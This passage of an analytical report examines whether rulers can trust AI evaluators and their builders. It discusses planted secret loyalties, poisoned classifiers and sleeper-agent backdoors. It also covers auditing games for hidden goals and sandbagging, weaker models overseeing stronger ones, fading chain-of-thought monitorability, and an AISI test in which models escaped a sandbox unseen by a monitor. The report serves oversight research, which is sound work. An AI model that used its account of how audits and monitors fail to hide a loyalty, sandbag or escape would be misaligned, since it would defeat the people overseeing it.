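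The timing also differs, because in the usual version of the model the supervisor agrees to hide something after finding it, while a builder can arrange for it to be hidden before anyone has done the work. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, come closer to this case by letting the agent pay the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up. I don't think this result carries over to AI evaluators, even though they make monitoring very cheap.

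 Their supervisor chooses whether to look at all. An evaluator looks at everything, and the builder influences what it counts as a problem.

Builders may also have motives unrelated to bribes. According to the committee, Tirole's later work allows for people who want to do the right thing as well as make money. A public-spirited supervisor costs a legitimate government less to keep honest, but may be the most dangerous person on the staff of a ruler planning a coup, because no reward would secure their help.

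### How a builder differs from a lieutenant

A builder can affect far more of the work than a lieutenant can. In the human version of the 10,000-worker organisation, a front-line supervisor oversees 8 workers and about 800 items a day. Each of the three people at the top is responsible for about a third of the organisation, but mostly sees it through other people's reports. A builder who changes the evaluator changes how it judges all 1,000,000 items.

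A builder also settles questions that never occurred to the ruler. Laffont and Tirole observe that the drafters of a constitution can't foresee every case. If they could, the only branch of government they would need is a court to enforce their instructions. Because they can't, someone needs the authority to fill the gaps. Rubrics have similar gaps, and the person who maintains the evaluator fills them for the whole workforce at once.

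Lieutenants usually need accomplices, which makes their misconduct easier to notice. A provincial governor who wants inspectors to go easy on a cousin's factory has to tell the inspectors, and each of them is a potential witness. Someone who builds an AI evaluator and has enough access to it may not have to tell anybody. Well-run companies do log changes to their software, and a log is better evidence than someone's memory of a conversation, but the ruler needs another expert to read it.

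Dismissing a lieutenant works better than dismissing someone who builds evaluators. A dismissed governor can no longer give orders, although friends in the province may keep their posts. When a builder leaves, the evaluator goes on scoring as before, and if its scores train new worker models, those models may pick up the builder's preferences too. More training doesn't necessarily remove those preferences. Dillingham and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behavior failed. These were worker models, but evaluators are usually language models as well. The ruler's best hope is that evaluators go out of date, because new people can then build a replacement from an untainted base model, and it need not inherit anything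 from the old evaluator.

Senior builders, including executives and technical leads, will probably also be among the last people AI replaces. Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and they find that AI companies have delegated decisions to AI least. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026, but senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still decide whether to start a costly training run or release a model. Senior builders also tend to have the widest access to training systems and the most plausible excuses for requesting exceptions to the rules. As junior staff disappear, fewer people remain who might question those exceptions.

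### Whether access amounts to power

The main objection is that access is not the same as power, and Weber himself makes a good version of this argument. He wrote that officials in a modern state are indispensable, but that we can't judge from that alone how powerful they are. Slaves were indispensable in economies that ran on their labour, yet they didn't rule. By the same reasoning, engineers who keep a ruler's evaluators running might be no more than well-paid servants.

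A ruler has many ways to keep them in that position, such as hiring from a large pool. Weber thought monarchs had a stronger hold over bureaucrats than over feudal lords because ambitious candidates were always waiting to replace an inconvenient official. This is again the advice of selectorate theory, but it works badly when only a handful of people can do the job, or when those people don't need the salary. Weber noted that only officials with money of their own could afford to risk dismissal, and many senior AI researchers have that kind of money.

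A ruler can also put pressure on the builders' employer. Dillingham and colleagues list several ways the US executive branch can influence AI companies. It signed defence agreements with four of them in 2025, worth up to $200 million each, controls export licences for chips, and can bring antitrust cases. They fear that officials could use these powers to get models biased in the officials' favour, or that companies would oblige without being asked. In that case the builders would depend on the ruler.

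Then there is prison. A regime can't meaningfully punish an evaluator, but it can punish the person who built it, so moving the dependence to builders at least gives the ruler somebody to threaten. Add a punishment that the builder regards as equivalent to losing $F$, with a chance $q$ of getting caught, and the condition for honesty becomes

$$s + qF \ge kD$$

In the example, the bribe is worth 50,000 to the builder. If prison is as bad as losing 1,000,000 and the chance of getting caught is 5%, the threat offsets the whole bribe and the ruler needn't pay a reward. If the chance is 1%, the threat offsets only 10,000, and the ruler has to pay the other 40,000.

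The reply to the objection starts from that 5%. Threats work only if the ruler can find out what the builder did, and the evaluator is the ruler's main instrument for finding things out. The ruler can't see whether an evaluator has treated a million items fairly in the way a landowner could see whether slaves had brought in the harvest. This is close to Weber's own position. Right after the example of the slaves, he says that a fully developed bureaucracy normally has enormous power, which he traces to superior knowledge and secrecy. Replacing a suspect builder doesn't solve the problem, because the ruler can't judge the new builder's work either. Weber similarly remarked that voters can assess an expert only by experience, after the expert has served.

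Builders who have no soldiers or followers of their own can also matter by helping someone who does. Weber observed that a bureaucracy works for anybody who gains control of it. An occupying army needs to change only the top officials. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on, undismayed, without him. A system of evaluators would probably change hands just as smoothly. A general who wins over the right builders might get a report that all is well while his plot goes ahead, whereas winning over a provincial governor would get him only one province.

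So this is a good objection to the claim that engineers will end up in charge, which has little evidence behind it. But it does little to refute the more modest claim that a ruler who relies on evaluators has to rely on their builders' honesty.

Monarchs who couldn't judge their experts made the experts judge each other. They set up permanent councils in which specialists wrote position papers and argued in front of the ruler, who approved or rejected the result. Weber describes this as a way for a ruler who was becoming a dilettante to use expert knowledge while using other experts to keep each one in check. The councils were cumbersome and faded away when governments needed quick, unambiguous decisions. No council could debate a million verdicts a day, but one might well keep up with builders' changes to rubrics and retraining of evaluators, which happen much less often.

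## The view that evaluator builders can be divided and checked

On a third view, a ruler can govern evaluator builders by splitting the work among rivals, paying outsiders to inspect it and punishing anyone who cheats. Financial auditing, a familiar counterpart to the royal councils that Weber described, works in much the same way. Shareholders can't check a large company's books themselves, so outside accountants do it for them. Few people worry that accountants will take over, even though big companies could hardly raise money without them.

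Part of the case is technical. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe four defences against tampering with AI models: securing the systems used for training, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model and monitoring it in use. They consider all four badly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will change that. But Banerjee has also argued that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which training gives a model goals that nobody intended. Some of his five reasons are much better than others.

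### Why a planted loyalty may be easier to fight than an accident

One reason is that defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker can plant a loyalty in their own model and study the traces it leaves. The attacker will also want to confirm that the loyalty took hold, so some way of detecting it may have to exist. Banerjee calls this a weak claim because he means only that such a method is possible. The claim is weaker still when the attacker is a builder. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker who knows the auditing methods can keep adjusting the loyalty until the model passes. An evaluator's builders may well know those methods, because they may run the audits themselves.

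Banerjee also expects attackers to have AI systems do the difficult training for them. An attacker would then have to instruct those systems in more or less ordinary language, and defenders could search the logs of conversations between humans and AI for the instructions. The logs would stay readable however clever the AI systems became. In the OpenBrain story, the chief executive's order to Agent-3 would be such an instruction. The argument is fairly good for broad loyalties, because a lone researcher probably couldn't instil one unaided. But a corrupt evaluator can do a lot of damage with a narrow loyalty, and researchers can already produce those. Somebody also has to keep the logs and read them, and Banerjee himself warns that senior people at AI companies can bypass monitoring.

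The most useful of the five reasons is that models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty. If one company's evaluator secretly serves John Doe, its rivals' evaluators probably don't, because he would have had to compromise every company. A government could therefore give the same work to several companies' models and investigate wherever they disagree. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect all the models at once, since every company faces the same technical problem. The check also works only if the models don't share other faults that would make them miss the same things. Banerjee adds that it could fail if one actor compromised all the leading companies, or if one company got so far ahead that no rival's model could check its work, which he thinks is more likely than not.

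Catching a human attacker also helps prevent the next attack. The company can dismiss the attacker, prosecutors can bring charges, and other companies in the industry can refuse to hire them. The company can then retrain the model with much more confidence. By contrast, discarding an accidentally misaligned model does not fix the training that produced it. Banerjee admits that a foreign intelligence service is harder to shut out than an employee.

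This reason depends on tracing the loyalty to somebody, which could be difficult because loyalties may also arise by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a model might come to favour its maker's chief executive just because it knows who made it, and that if such accidents were common, they would provide cover for deliberate loyalties. A guilty builder could say the behaviour was unintended, as xAI did about Grok, and investigators might struggle to prove otherwise.

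Finally, the list of plausible beneficiaries is short. Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority ones: senior officials in hostile states, the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. Including every technical insider with access to training systems adds lower-priority names and brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. An auditor can test a model for loyalty to each of them, whereas accidental goals could be almost anything.

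The amount of testing required is no obstacle. If an auditor wrote 100 test items for each of 2,000 names, that would be 200,000 items, a fifth of what the evaluators in the earlier example judge in a day. But the loyalty might not affect the evaluator's judgment of any of them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with narrow loyalties and found that auditors did better when they knew the beneficiary, though they still seldom succeeded. The short list is also better suited to detecting coups than ordinary corruption. An evaluator's builder who wants to sell building permits could make it loyal to a property company, which wouldn't be on anybody's list of 2,000 names.

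Banerjee claims that secret loyalties are easier to stop than accidental misalignment, not that they are easy to stop. He isn't confident that the leading companies have the monitoring, logging and security that his argument requires.

### Several suppliers and outside auditors

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the maker of the systems being evaluated. Suppose a ministry buys its worker models and its evaluator from company A. One corrupt group at A could train a behavior into the worker models and train the evaluator to overlook it. If company B supplies the evaluator, the group needs accomplices at B, and it risks exposure each time it approaches someone.

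The evaluator may be easy to corrupt. The agenda cites a 2026 experiment in which Bowers and colleagues used 32 poisoned training examples to plant a hidden trigger in a constitutional classifier, a filter for forbidden content. The filter otherwise worked well enough that deliberate attempts to break it would probably not have revealed the tampering.

Buying from two companies gives little protection against someone who can pressure both. Dillingham and colleagues have this worry about the US executive branch. Its agencies have good reason to look for models that favour a company or a foreign state, but no incentive to look for loyalty to the executive, and every institution that can now evaluate the leading models for the government is part of the executive. They propose an independent technical team under Congress, with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. The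 team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

In its report on coups, Forethought also proposes outside audits for secret loyalties. It considers the leaders of AI projects the most dangerous source of such loyalties, especially after they have replaced their staff with AI systems that obey them alone. An audit that those leaders control would offer little protection.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from the University of Oxford, distinguishes four arrangements for writing the tests. A government can write them itself, write them with contractors, or fund third parties through grants. The fourth option is for the AI companies to write them. A company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own models, but outsiders may lack the information and skill to do so. The paper proposes developing a market of third-party evaluators, with accreditation, public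 tools and help in arranging access to the companies.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders have already checked some of Anthropic's work in this way. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later used this model as an investigator and judge in its audit of Mythos Preview. The report covered the risk that the model might act on its own goals in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models or distorting decisions inside a major government.

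According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR the full report, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of its internal review. Anthropic's staff also answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting arguments weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

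METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. It thought the model might recognise the tests as artificial, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also objected to a staff survey that Anthropic used as its main evidence that the model couldn't soon replace a junior researcher. Five of the 16 participants originally thought this was likely or already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so the final count was none. METR suspected that the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

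One Anthropic test dealt directly with evaluators by checking whether Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing worrying, but the older Opus 4.5 did most of the grading, and METR's doubts about artificial scenarios apply here too. METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews and having people verify the results.

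Anthropic revised its report in response to the review, and METR then withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information, and during this pilot Anthropic could also veto publication. METR ended up rewording only one minor point, and it hopes future reviews will have no veto. A ruler would learn more from this review than from Anthropic's report alone. The review is still weak evidence about builders, because METR was assessing an argument about accidental goals, not looking for something an Anthropic employee had planted.

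### The audit law in Illinois

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, but an Illinois law, SB 315, will require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement starts a year later, so nobody has yet carried out an audit under it.

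Illinois is the first state to require such audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but it was dropped from both laws. The delay until 2028 leaves time to train auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes Illinois as one of several states that regulated AI despite a warning from the president not to.

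The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Each developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks whether it has met the Act's requirements. The plan has to explain how the developer stops both insiders and outsiders from modifying unreleased models without permission, so the auditor would look at one of the main protections against a dishonest builder. But under the Act, a catastrophic risk is one that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks. The harm from an evaluator that quietly favoured somebody's permit applications would fall well below that threshold.

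Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid them to take notes or copies and require them to work on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report. The fine for not having an audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

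The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids the two from having a financial interest in each other and from tying the payment to the result. Still, an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to favor the developer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits of factories. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

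It worked badly anyway, because plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample. At the lower price, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers randomly picked about half of the experiment's 473 plants for new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

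Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges' measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, and the new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from choosing better auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

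Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the changes mattered most, because the plants got all of them at once. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop an auditor from also taking bribes. And if plants could still pick their auditors, repeat measurements would do little, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

The Illinois law has none of the main features of the new rules. A tougher version could have a public agency assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that the developers finance, and send a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. This would probably make auditors more honest, but the analogy with Gujarat has limits. The colleges could check an auditor's work by measuring the same pollutants at the same outlet, but no instrument measures an evaluator's loyalty. A second team could confirm that the auditor ran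 the tests and reported the results truthfully, but not that the tests would catch a well-hidden loyalty. Gujarat's regulator also had 42 audit firms available in the first year, and there may not be that many that can audit a leading AI model.

Cheating didn't disappear in Gujarat either. Under the new rules, 39% of particle readings were still just below the legal limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' measurements at the same plants.

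### Every checker is someone else to trust

The Gujarat reform also needed more people to assign the auditors, hold the money, repeat the measurements and calculate the bonuses. A ruler who followed all the advice about evaluators would need a second supplier, an outside auditor, somebody to accredit the auditor, and a team to repeat the auditor's tests. The ruler couldn't do any of these jobs, so would have to trust the people who did. So the obvious objection to the third view is that it spreads the ruler's dependence over more people without removing it.

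Having to depend on more people isn't much of an objection for an honest principal, because one good checker can be enough to expose a corrupt evaluator. Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and an honest one would notice the problem. The chance that all of them are corrupt falls from 10% with one checker to 0.1% with three, so the principal depends much less on any one of them. Dividing the work also weakens a builder's power to withhold the service, since a ministry with three suppliers can carry on if one quits.

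A ruler with something to hide has the opposite problem, because all of the checkers have to keep quiet. If each has a 5% chance of exposing the ruler's plans, three checkers give a 14% chance of exposure and ten give 40%. With $n$ checkers, each corrupt with probability $p$ and likely to talk with probability $q$, the two risks are

$$P(\text{all corrupt}) = p^n \qquad P(\text{someone talks}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

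Adding checkers reduces the first risk and increases the second. A ruler planning to arrest the opposition might try to keep the checkers from learning what the evaluators are for, as OpenBrain's chief executive did with the employees who gave him access. But to confirm that an evaluator would penalise a worker model for refusing to draft the arrest warrants, a checker would have to learn that the arrests are planned.

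The public may want outside checkers for this reason. Dillingham and colleagues add that regular audits could help companies resist pressure. If an official wanted a hidden loyalty, the company could say that the auditors would find it. If outside testing became normal, a later government that shut the testers out would also attract attention.

A ruler could try to get the technical benefits without the publicity by making all the checkers report privately to the palace and threatening them with prison if they talk. That would lower $q$, but it could easily raise $p$. A powerful minister or general can more easily intimidate checkers who can't go to a court, a parliament or a newspaper, and if the same person can intimidate all of them, adding more won't help the ruler much.

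## Can a ruler test an evaluator built by someone else?

A ruler who doesn't want many checkers could test the evaluator personally. The simplest way is to spot-check its verdicts for any that wrongly favour somebody, which takes no technical skill and doesn't require the builders' cooperation. With enough reading, this works against many kinds of favouritism, but the reading can take from two days to most of two years, depending mainly on what the ruler already knows.

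### The arithmetic of spot checks

Let $p$ be the share of items in which the evaluator favours someone, and $r$ the chance that the reader recognises such an item as wrong. One randomly chosen item then exposes the favouritism with probability $pr$ and fails to expose it with probability $1 - pr$. The chance that $n$ items in a row all fail is $(1 - pr)^n$, so the chance of catching at least one case is

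$$P = 1 - (1 - pr)^n$$

A ruler who wants a 95% chance can set $P$ to 0.95 and solve for the number of items:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1 - pr)} \approx \frac{3}{pr}$$

Suppose the evaluator judges a million items a day and favours someone in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 items a day. The ruler still reads 100 items a day.

| Where the ruler looks | Favoured items | Share of them the ruler recognises | Items to read for a 95% chance | Days |
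|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, at random | 1 in 10,000 | All | About 30,000 | 300 |
| Everywhere, at random | 1 in 10,000 | Half | About 60,000 | 600 |
| Only in the affected class | 1 in 50 | All | 149 | 1.5 |
| Only in the affected class | 1 in 50 | Half | 299 | 3 |

By day 300 the evaluator has given somebody 30,000 favourable verdicts. Aimed checks are 200 times faster, but only if the ruler knows which class of items to check. If all 100 favoured items a day come from one class, such as the permit applications from one city, and the rate there is 1 in 50, that class contains 5,000 items a day. A million items divide into 200 classes of that size. A ruler who has no idea which class to suspect, and reads 149 items from each, may have to read 29,800 items, about as many as with random checks.

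To form a good suspicion, the ruler needs to know who might benefit and which decisions that person cares about. There is at least a short list of likely names. The ruler also needs a way to select the right items without relying on the builders. If the builders' software selects "all applications from the harbour district", it can leave some out. In practice, a good suspicion often starts when someone, such as an official if the ruler still has any, notices that one company never gets turned down.

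The table also assumes that one bad verdict proves favouritism, but evaluators make accidental errors too. If this one wrongly passes 1% of items by accident, 30,000 random checks will find about 300 accidental errors and 3 favours, and the ruler has to notice that those 3 benefit the same party. Aimed checks make the favouritism easier to detect. Among 500 items from the affected class, accidents would account for about 5 wrong passes and favouritism for another 10. Fifteen errors instead of the expected five are hard to attribute to chance, so a realistic aimed check takes about a week.

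If the evaluator shows favouritism only in close calls, $r$ may be nearly zero, because each verdict is defensible. The formula then gives almost no chance of detecting this, however many verdicts one person reads. And if the evaluator judges fairly until the week of a coup, $p$ is zero until that week, so reading earlier verdicts won't reveal the problem.

### Inventing cases

The ruler can get around some of this by submitting invented items. The easiest way is to change only a name. The ruler's office submits 100 borderline permit applications under the suspected company's name, and the same 100 under the name of a company that doesn't exist. If the evaluator passes 90 of the first batch and 50 of the second, it is favouring the company, and nobody has to show that any single verdict was wrong.

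*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends matched comparisons of this kind for a prioritised set of beneficiaries. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that a loyal model has to recognise its beneficiary, particularly if it takes instructions from that person, so testers can try impersonating the beneficiary to see what the model does. But it warns that a competent attacker could have prepared the model for such obvious tests. Swapping names won't help either if the loyalty depends on a code phrase the testers don't know.

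Invented cases are probably the best test a ruler can run without experts. They can catch a builder who was careless, or who thought the ruler would never check. They have to look like ordinary business, because both the model and the builders may respond differently to an obvious test. The test is mostly wasted if the ruler asks the builders to run it.

### What specialists found in auditing games

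Specialists have practised on harder cases in auditing games. One team plants something in a model, and other people who don't know what it is try to find it. The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to produce whatever the model believed reward models would score highly, even where this exploited a fault in the scoring and the user wouldn't want the result.

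Four teams investigated the model. Three could examine its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its responses, and it failed. Access to the training data seems to have mattered most. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the auditors identified the goal after they found the data that had implanted it. But the game had only one model and four teams, and the successful teams all had both kinds of extra access, so the results can't show how much each kind helped.

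Finding the incriminating data can settle the question quickly, provided that nobody has removed it. The organisers of the game left it in place, but a dishonest builder would have every reason to hand over an edited copy.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tried something similar with many more models and an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made 10 guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

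When the auditor could do only what a person can do in a chat interface, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. With summaries from Petri, a public tool related to Anthropic's behavioural audit, it did slightly worse, at 30.9%. Petri did help with some behaviours. With its summaries, the auditor spotted a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 using chat alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve chances for dramatic sabotage, which is not how a biased permit evaluator would reveal its bias.

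The most successful tool, which reached 58.0%, used a second model to write varied opening passages, which the model under investigation continued as raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues class this as a black-box technique because it doesn't involve looking inside the model. But an ordinary chat interface doesn't offer it, so a ruler who rents an evaluator may need the company's permission even for this black-box technique.

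Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. The same tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group but did little better than plain chat on the hardest. Builders choose the training method, so they have some control over how hard their evaluator is to audit. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably raise all these figures, but even a successful investigation could leave the ruler with one correct suspicion and nine wrong ones.

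Outside audits have missed some planted loyalties altogether, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

### Accusing the wrong builder

Every model in AuditBench had something hidden in it. But a ruler doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a false accusation could mean imprisoning an honest engineer and throwing out a good evaluator. For this reason, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some models that were not sandbagging, which means hiding their ability during a test. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

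One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and the other three did their best but had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 working hours to identify the two that sandbagged. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that sandbagged, so they classified one model out of five correctly. Tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average.

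The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. This time they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only 2 of the 5 correctly. Training on a single correct example of the test task was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It was less useful for detecting sandbagging because it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging.

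Retraining the evaluator on correct verdicts might be more useful to a ruler than testing it for bias, because retraining could perhaps remove a bias without anyone proving that it existed. This is speculative, since the game was about hidden ability and a loyalty might be harder to remove. Retraining also has the same difficulty as the spot checks. Training on tasks where the models weren't holding back did not fix their performance on tasks where they were, so the ruler would again have to know which class of items to use.

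The game had only five models and one team of testers, too few to give a reliable error rate. But it does show that competent people with weeks to work can be badly wrong in both directions when someone is trying to fool them.

### When the tester is weaker than the evaluator

If the ruler owns an older model that has proved trustworthy, it could be used to test a newer evaluator. The older model would be judging something more capable than itself. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often this kind of oversight succeeds. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini that tries to get past it.

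They borrow the Elo rating system from chess. Many models play each other in both roles, and each one gets a rating as a Guard, $E_G$, and another as a Houdini, $E_H$, so that the difference predicts who wins:

$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins 1 in 11.

These ratings measure skill at one game, so Engels and colleagues also need a measure of general ability. They use scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and work out how skill in each game changes with general ability. A model below some minimum can't play at all, and above some maximum extra ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses. Between those points, they assume that skill rises with general ability in a straight line. If that line is steeper for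 Guards than for Houdinis, oversight gets easier as models improve.

They also allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each work 80% of the time both work only 64% of the time. The table shows their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using whatever number of stages works best.

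| Game | The Houdini's task | The Guard's task | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argue for an assigned answer against another debater | Pick the right answer without seeing the source text | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Secretly eliminate the other players | Find the culprit through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malfunction in a program that still passes its tests | Notice the malfunction | 10.0% |
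| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. The slopes are more encouraging. In debate and the wargame, Guards improved with general ability while Houdinis hardly did. Houdinis gained more in Backdoor Code, but only because the stronger ones more often produced a malfunction that worked, not because they disguised it better.

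These estimates come from early 2025 models role-playing in games much simpler than real oversight. The percentages will not carry over to a ministry's permit evaluator, but they make it hard to believe that an old model's trustworthiness is enough to make it a good check on a much stronger one.

The comparison also leaves out the builder's role in planted loyalties. In these games the Houdini has to outwit the Guard by itself, but an evaluator with a narrow loyalty needn't be clever, because a clever builder has already made the plan. The gap that matters to the ruler may therefore be the one between the builders and the testers, which a better testing model only partly narrows.

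### Reading the evaluator's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, which gives the ruler something to check besides the verdict. If an evaluator writes that it is passing an application because of who sent it, a simple text search will find the sentence. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions. According to the paper, the leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

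Later publications were less encouraging for the ruler. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight* drew on 25 expert interviews and predicted that much of today's oversight would erode unless somebody intervened. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some had weakened faster than AISI anticipated.

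AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Deciding to favour an applicant is surely easier than solving such problems, so a current model could do it without writing down any reasoning for the ruler to find.

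In AISI's tests, recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when explicitly told to. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, which would reassure someone monitoring a long research project, but an evaluator can judge a permit in a few hundred words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

Monitoring only a model's actions has also become less reliable. In another AISI test, models tried to get out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so an undetected escape happened in about 16% of them. AISI tested a pre-release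 version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. A ruler who sets one model to watch another would face the risk of undetected escapes in addition to the separate risk of a corrupt monitor.

A model's written reasoning is weakest as evidence against the builder a ruler should worry about most, one who trains a habit directly into the model, because the model then has no need to reason about the habit. The organisers of the sandbagging game said this was true of their own models, so their testers couldn't rely on reading the chain of thought.

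### Looking inside the model

The remaining option is to inspect the model's activations, the numbers inside it while it works. Interpretability research tries to make sense of these numbers. If the field were mature, a ruler could check, without relying on what the evaluator wrote or what its builders promised, whether the evaluator treats one company's name as special.

Interpretability isn't mature yet. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team has moved toward work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning now reveals less. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its thinking, which makes monitors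 that read activations more urgent. Anthropic already uses some of these monitors in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change a year earlier at Google DeepMind, whose team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems.

The auditing games support the same conclusion. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered the models' internal activity raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models. On models that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations, the rate barely changed from about 34%. In the sandbagging game, the probes correctly flagged one model that was sandbagging but also flagged some that were not, and the testers had trouble deciding when to trust the probes.

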